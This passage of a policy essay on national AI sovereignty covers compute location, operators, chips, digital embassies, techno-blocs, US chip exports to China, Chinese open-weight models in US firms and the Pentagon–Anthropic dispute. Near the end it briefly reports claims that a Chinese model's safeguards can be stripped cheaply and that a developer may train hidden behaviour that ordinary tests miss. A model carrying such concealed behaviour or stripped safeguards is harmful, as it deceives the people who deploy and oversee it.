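Rented compute is a problem for all three tests. A Chinese company that trains a model in a foreign data centre uses compute that it neither hosts nor owns, and it can lose access if the operator's government objects.

### One data centre under the three tests

An American company could run a data centre in a third country on Nvidia chips, and that country's ministries could use it to run a Chinese open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

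The host country passes the location test because its courts can give the company orders and its police can enter the building. It fails the operator test because American law can require the company to hand over data, and the US government could order the company to stop serving a customer. It also fails the chip test, but the consequences would be slower. If Nvidia stopped selling to the country, the installed chips would keep working, and the country would have trouble only when it wanted to replace them or add more.

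None of the tests covers the model. The Chinese developer cannot withdraw a copy that the host has already downloaded, and the host can move that copy to another data centre. But decisions made in China shaped the model's answers, and the host will depend on the developer for new versions unless it can retrain the model itself. Singh and Sengupta warn that a country can gradually lose control even of a model it controlled at first, through updates and links to outside services.

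So the American operator, rather than the Chinese developer, could interrupt the service today, even if the ministries worry more about the Chinese model. Such a state might gain more from arranging a second operator than from trying to design its own chips.

### Digital embassies

In a digital embassy, a state keeps legal authority over computer systems in another country. In 2017 Estonia agreed with Luxembourg to keep copies of its most important government databases in a data centre there, so that the Estonian government could keep working if its territory were attacked or occupied. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the premises without Estonia's permission, much as they may not enter a foreign embassy. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would let foreign states apply their own law to data centres on Saudi soil.

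By the location test, the Estonian system counts towards Luxembourg's sovereignty, although Luxembourg has no right to inspect it. A purely territorial account cannot explain this combination. The arrangement is less of a problem for Westphalian sovereignty, since ordinary embassies also stand on the host's territory and depend on its consent.

The arrangement will probably be harder to extend to AI. Copies of government databases need little space and power, but a large AI cluster needs a lot of electricity and a steady supply of new chips. A treaty that keeps the host's police out does not guarantee either.

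### Keeping things out and getting things in

Demchak and Dombrowski thought cyber borders were feasible because people built the network and governments can give orders to its owners. They did not apply this argument to AI, so the following comparison is an inference from it.

Data centres fit the "Cyber Westphalia" thesis better than cables do because they are large and stay in one place. But while a government can get a website blocked by ordering a telecom company to do it, ordering a data centre operator to train a leading model achieves nothing unless the chips are already there. A state can build a cyber border, which mainly keeps things out, without anyone's help, whereas sovereign AI mainly requires getting and keeping scarce inputs that sellers can refuse to supply.

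If the inference is right, national AI programmes should consist mostly of purchases, and their success should depend on sellers as well as budgets.

The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of about Rs 10,000 crore, or $1.14 billion. Much of its compute programme subsidises the use of chips that private providers own, and by late 2025 it had made about 38,000 chips available. Most of the providers are Indian, so the programme does fairly well on where the chips are and who operates them, but the chips are foreign designs. By the Carnegie Endowment's figures, the largest American technology companies will spend some $670 billion on compute in 2026, which equals the mission's entire budget about every fifteen hours. The comparison is a little unfair, because those companies serve customers worldwide and India does not need to match them to run useful models. Singh and Sengupta argue that India is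 paying for inputs without building the institutions to control how models behave after release.

In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips, and in April it raised the number to as many as five. This is also mainly a plan to acquire computing power. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act comes closer to excluding foreign providers. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* describes the act as setting four tiers of sovereignty requirements and aiming to keep non-European providers from running cloud infrastructure for sensitive work. The EU's combination of the two approaches counts against a sharp contrast between excluding and acquiring. However, excluding American operators only helps if European ones can do the same work.

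**Saudi Arabia.** The kingdom founded a state-backed AI company, HUMAIN, in 2025 to build data centres and Arabic language models. The kingdom has far more money to spend than most governments, but it still needed American permission to buy advanced Nvidia chips. The US government approved up to 35,000 in November 2025. This case is the clearest support for the inference. It also shows a gap in Singh and Sengupta's model, where the budget is the only limit on what a state can spend on compute. The model would need a separate limit to account for a seller's refusal.

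So far, national programmes have not reduced the American lead. The US share of newly acquired compute was higher in the first half of 2026 than its average since 2022. Other countries' compute may still have grown a great deal despite their smaller share, because the total is growing fast.

### How much control is enough

Most of the literature concludes that almost no state can achieve full sovereignty. Brookings (2026) instead recommends "managed interdependence", in which a government would list its dependencies layer by layer, deal first with those it can realistically change, find more than one supplier, and use technical standards and procurement rules to make sure it can switch between them. This is sensible advice for the data centre in the example above, where a second operator would help, but it is less useful where there is no second supplier, as with the manufacture of leading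 chips.

Singh and Sengupta also favour managed interdependence and derive the best level of openness to foreign technology, O, from their model. The benefits of openness grow more and more slowly, as g ln(1 + kO), while the risk grows steadily, as pO. If α is the weight a government gives to sovereignty and λ is its sensitivity to risk, the best level is

O = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k

as long as the result lies between 0 and 1. The state's own compute does not appear in this formula. Two governments with the same priorities and the same exposure to risk would get the same advice, even if one had large data centres of its own and the other had none. That seems wrong, because a country with something to fall back on can afford to depend more on others.

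*Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) bases its argument on an "N-2 problem": only the United States and China can come close to controlling every layer of AI, and all other states depend on one or both. Its main example is from June 2026. By its account, the US government gave Anthropic ninety minutes to restrict two models to American citizens, and the company withdrew them worldwide.

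Proponents of shared compute think that rules alone cannot protect states that depend on AI systems owned by others, since the owners can withdraw them. They propose that groups of states share a modest amount of compute, enough to take over essential work during a disruption. Members would still depend on outside systems, but that dependence would be reversible. Each member would also contribute what it does best. Taiwan makes chips but scores low on governance, and the EU is the other way round.

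This is a more realistic goal than self-sufficiency, and it fits the observation that chips keep working after sales stop. But shared compute would not have restored access to the two withdrawn models. The coalition would also need its own models, or open-weight ones it had already downloaded and tested. Its members would have to agree in advance whose hospitals and ministries would get priority in an emergency, which may be harder than buying the chips.

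Yew and colleagues are concerned instead that companies now sell "sovereign" clouds, models and data centres, and so get to define what the word means. They compare this with twentieth-century oil agreements in the Middle East, under which governments held formal sovereignty while American and British companies controlled production. They concede that the analogy is imperfect, because the oil companies came to extract a resource, while AI companies present themselves as supplying one.

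Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveyed the sovereignty products sold by Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI, and found that they can increase domestic control over infrastructure and data but often rearrange the buyer's dependence. A "sovereign" cloud that keeps data in the country and gives local staff the encryption keys is an improvement on an ordinary one, but it fails the operator test if the seller can still shut it down from abroad. Yew and colleagues recommend measuring how much technology passes to the buyer, which would help a government tell before it signs whether a product would increase its control or rearrange its dependence.

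## Whether AI is dividing into nations or blocs

The 2011 article expected each state to build its own border. By 2017 Demchak thought democracies could not defend themselves this way. Her testimony *Key Trends across a Maturing Cyberspace affecting U.S. and China Future Influences* (2017) argued that states of every kind were building borders, but that authoritarian governments were setting the pattern. China had shown them that a country could control its internet and still grow rich. Chinese companies also sold the equipment. The telecom manufacturer Huawei was building mobile networks in developing countries for almost nothing up front. Huawei and some Western firms would include the means to censor or cut off users if a government wanted them.

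Demchak counted only 30 to 40 stable democracies, which together had about a tenth of the world's people. She thought each was too small to pay for its own defences or to resist Chinese rules and products for long. She proposed a "cyber resilience alliance" of at least 900 million people. Its members would share sensors that detect attacks, fund research together and rebuild the internet's insecure foundations, and would involve technology companies in the defence. The members would also stop opposing national borders online, because she thought this opposition pushed other governments towards China.

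Demchak writes that China accepts only population as the measure of a peer, but her proposed alliance would have about two thirds of China's population. She leaves out India, the one democracy that could close the gap. The alliance could still match China in wealth and skilled people, which is probably the better argument for it.

### Four advantages in AI conflict

Demchak extended this argument to AI in "Four Horsemen of AI Conflict", her chapter in *AI, China, Russia, and the Global Order* (Ahmed, Bajema et al., 2018), a collection for American defence planners. The horsemen are advantages that help a state prevail when both sides use AI.

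| Advantage | Meaning | Who held it in 2018, according to Demchak |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | A population and economy large enough to supply data, engineers and money | China |
| Speed | Developing AI, and analysing and acting with it, faster than an opponent | The democracies, for the moment |
| Foreknowledge | Knowing what an opponent knows and can do | Neither fully, but China was gaining |
| Strategic coherence | Setting a national goal and getting companies, universities and agencies to pursue it | China |

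The advantages reinforce one another. A large country can collect more data, which helps it predict what its opponents will do, and a coherent government can act on the prediction. Demchak's evidence on foreknowledge includes the theft of records from the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps files on American federal employees.

Scale has mattered less than she expected, at least when measured by population. Leading AI needs enormous numbers of chips, and the United States has far more of them than China despite having about a quarter of its population. Her point about coherence has held up better, as American policy on chip exports shows. But it also complicates her own proposal, called the Cyber Operational Resilience Alliance in the chapter. If democracies struggle to agree on a strategy at home, thirty or more of them will find it harder to agree on one together. She answers in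 the testimony that NATO and the European Union also did not exist until states needed them.

### Whether an alliance can be Westphalian

Alliances are compatible with Westphalian sovereignty. The German princes of 1648 could make them, and NATO's members remain sovereign states. A government that shares warnings about attacks with its allies still decides what crosses its own border.

Demchak wants a closer arrangement than that, with defences integrated enough for the alliance to act as one power. Suppose a joint centre could block hostile traffic at every member's gateways within seconds. No parliament could approve each decision in time, so authority over the border would in practice move to the centre. If a member could neither refuse a block that the others wanted nor leave and still have working defences, the effective border would run around the alliance, and the term "Westphalian"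 would fit poorly.

The proposal also changes the 2011 argument, in which states acting separately produced a stable order without intending to. In the testimony, democracies that act separately lose. The alliance is therefore a recommendation, and evidence that states are building their own borders does not make them more likely to join in a shared one.

### Techno-blocs and the power of companies

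Stephen Weymouth, a professor at Georgetown University, also expects states to group together, but he attributes the division of the digital economy to governments' efforts to confront private AI companies (*Digital Disintegration*, *International Organization*, 2025). He calls the handful of firms that control advanced chips, cloud services and the leading models "digital warlords", and their hold over these inputs "infrastructural power". Nvidia, for example, supplies 92 percent of the graphics chips in data centres, and its proprietary programming system, CUDA, has become the industry standard. Trade agreements offer governments little help because they bind states, not companies.

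Governments either act alone, with measures such as export controls and bans on foreign apps, or form techno-blocs, groups of states that share key AI inputs with each other and restrict outsiders' access to them. Companies join these blocs as partners. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates offered the United States investment and cheap energy and agreed to adopt American security standards. In return it got access to leading Nvidia chips and a large data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, which American cloud providers will run with the Emirati company G42.

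Weymouth uses the word "bloc" rather loosely. He counts the European Union because foreign companies must follow its rules to sell there, but those rules do not keep chips or models from anyone else. States can also belong to several blocs at once. An Emirati fund is helping to pay for French data centres, and Germany plans to run OpenAI's models for its public services in the cloud of SAP, a German company. If nearly any deal between a government and a technology company can form a bloc, finding many blocs is weak evidence that AI is dividing.

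### How to tell the two causes apart

Demchak points to a foreign threat as the cause, while Weymouth points to corporate power. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) is closer to Demchak. Its causal diagram shows a rival's growing AI power leading a state to add chips, electricity, water and skilled workers, while the rival tries to damage those supplies. Clancy and Naugle have not yet turned the diagram into a simulation, so they explain how rivalry could drive states towards AI sovereignty but have not tested whether it does.

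In most countries, it is hard to tell whether the government fears foreign rivals or corporate power, because the powerful companies it depends on are also foreign. A French minister who worries about relying on Microsoft may be worried about the company or about the US government. The United States and China are more useful cases because both have dominant companies of their own. A government that mainly fears foreign rivals can be expected to support its own companies, while one that mainly fears corporate power can be expected to restrain them as well as foreign ones. China has restrained its own companies to some extent. Weymouth cites research showing that it let its e-commerce platforms grow and then cracked down on them as they became influential.

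Governments' reactions to open-weight models offer another test of whether they fear companies or other countries. Because developers cannot withdraw downloaded copies, these models should reassure a government that fears corporate power, but not one that fears the country the model came from.

### American chip exports

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, and it later coordinated its controls with the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make essential chipmaking equipment. The controls were plainly aimed at China, and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued for years against giving up the Chinese market. Corporate concentration made the policy practical, since Washington had to control only a few suppliers. Weymouth's theory therefore explains how Washington could impose the controls better than it explains why Washington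 wanted them.

The Biden administration's last version of the export controls, the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into tiers by how closely they aligned with American security interests. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025 and two months later ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to applications. That policy may well draw customers into an American bloc, but it makes the large companies more powerful. Weymouth allows for this by saying that states may either constrain these companies or co-opt them, but then almost any policy fits the theory.

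Washington's treatment of the H200, an older Nvidia chip, fits neither cause well. The Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell it to China through a route that let the government collect a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026, American officials approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to records released by a House committee and reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). If most were H200s, delivering them all would have increased China's computing power by almost a third, based on ChinaTalk's estimate of its current total.

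Few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China at first. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reports that both Washington and Beijing were scrutinising the trade. Kessler had meanwhile pressed his staff to approve sales faster, sometimes over other agencies' objections, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, which cites The Information.

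Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in a single quarter, and in November Nvidia stopped them even though it still had American approval, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). Nvidia announced the halt a day after Washington issued new export rules and less than two weeks after Huang's departure. Later that week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

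The US government allowed chip sales to China in return for a share of the price and hurried Nvidia's licences, so neither fear of China alone nor a wish to curb Nvidia explains its policy. Nvidia's decision to stop gives Weymouth's argument some support, because the company ended sales that the state still allowed. But Nvidia set up a board committee on national security and export controls the same day, which suggests that it was adjusting to political pressure. The supply of chips is dividing, although the restrictions have changed several times in a year.

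### Chinese models in American companies

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They had investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with its guests and hosts. It adds that DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, and that neither company has paid the developers.

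These models are hard to stop at a border because a model's weights are a file of numbers that anyone can copy once it is in the country. Airbnb runs its copies on servers in the United States, so a customer's question creates no foreign traffic for the kind of filter that Demchak and Dombrowski described to inspect. A filter could look for the original file on its way in, but further training or compression changes the numbers, and the file no longer matches. When the download is free, customs officers also have no payment to trace.

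The Commerce Department has put Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, on the Entity List, which restricts what Americans may export to the company but doesn't stop them from downloading its models. The chairmen write that Zhipu's newest model can build complete cyber attacks on its own, and that anyone can strip out its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

Governments have more control over who uses a model than over who has it. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists recommendations that would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Another would create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in a product. A government can enforce these rules through contracts and audits, although a supplier may not know that a model it bought under another name began as Qwen.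 The chairmen also want a national effort to develop American open-weight models. In September, Congress was already considering a bill to promote them, according to *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026).

The chairmen compare the models with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress set aside $5 billion to remove. The comparison exaggerates how hard the models are to replace. DoorDash estimated that replacing one deeply embedded model would take six months, which is troublesome but much easier than replacing equipment on thousands of radio towers. Running the models on American servers also greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China, as the committees acknowledge. Their stronger concern is that a developer may have trained a model to behave in ways that ordinary tests miss.

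This case favours the foreign-threat explanation. Alibaba has less power over Airbnb than a company selling access to a hosted model would have, but the chairmen are still worried because they think Chinese developers increasingly answer to Beijing.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Corporate power is more clearly at issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), from The Next Web, traces the dispute to Anthropic's request for assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a kind of warning American officials have more often given about foreign firms such as Huawei.

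The courts have disagreed. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

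The quarrel, which involved no foreign government, was over whether a company could set conditions on a state's use of its technology. That is very close to what Weymouth means by infrastructural power. But this is only one case, and the California ruling points to a more specific motive, the wish to punish a critic. The Pentagon may also have wanted unrestricted use of the technology because of foreign enemies, in which case both causes contributed.

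If the danger is that a developer can influence a model after delivery, as the appeals court reasoned, then a downloaded copy of the Chinese model Qwen is safer than a model that Anthropic hosts. The danger in Qwen comes from choices its developer made before release. A government that wants to guard against both dangers needs to inspect models as well as choose suppliers, and buying American solves neither problem. Its most practical tool against either is its own purchasing.

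### Dependence in both directions

American and Chinese AI still depend on each other. The House chairmen found that Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and train their own systems on them, and that American firms were helping to supply training data. ChinaTechNews.com reports in *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial-scale fraud* (2026) that a separate House investigation alleges Beijing wants to control every layer of AI and is using smuggling networks to obtain advanced chips. If so, China still relies on American technology in its effort to become self-sufficient.

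Clancy and Naugle's measures help explain why states accept such dependence. They measure a country's AI power partly by its total computing capacity, and its sovereignty by the share of that capacity it controls. A country with 2 units of its own has a sovereignty score of 1. If it gains access to 3 foreign units, its capacity rises to 5 and its score falls to 0.4. A government under pressure from a rival may well accept that loss of sovereignty to gain power.

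Whether AI is dividing depends on which part of it is meant. Networks are not dividing by Mueller's standard, because they all still use the same protocol. Rules and the supply of the most advanced chips are diverging. The market for open-weight models remains international, but China could change that more easily than the United States, because stopping a release is easier than recalling one. Some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.
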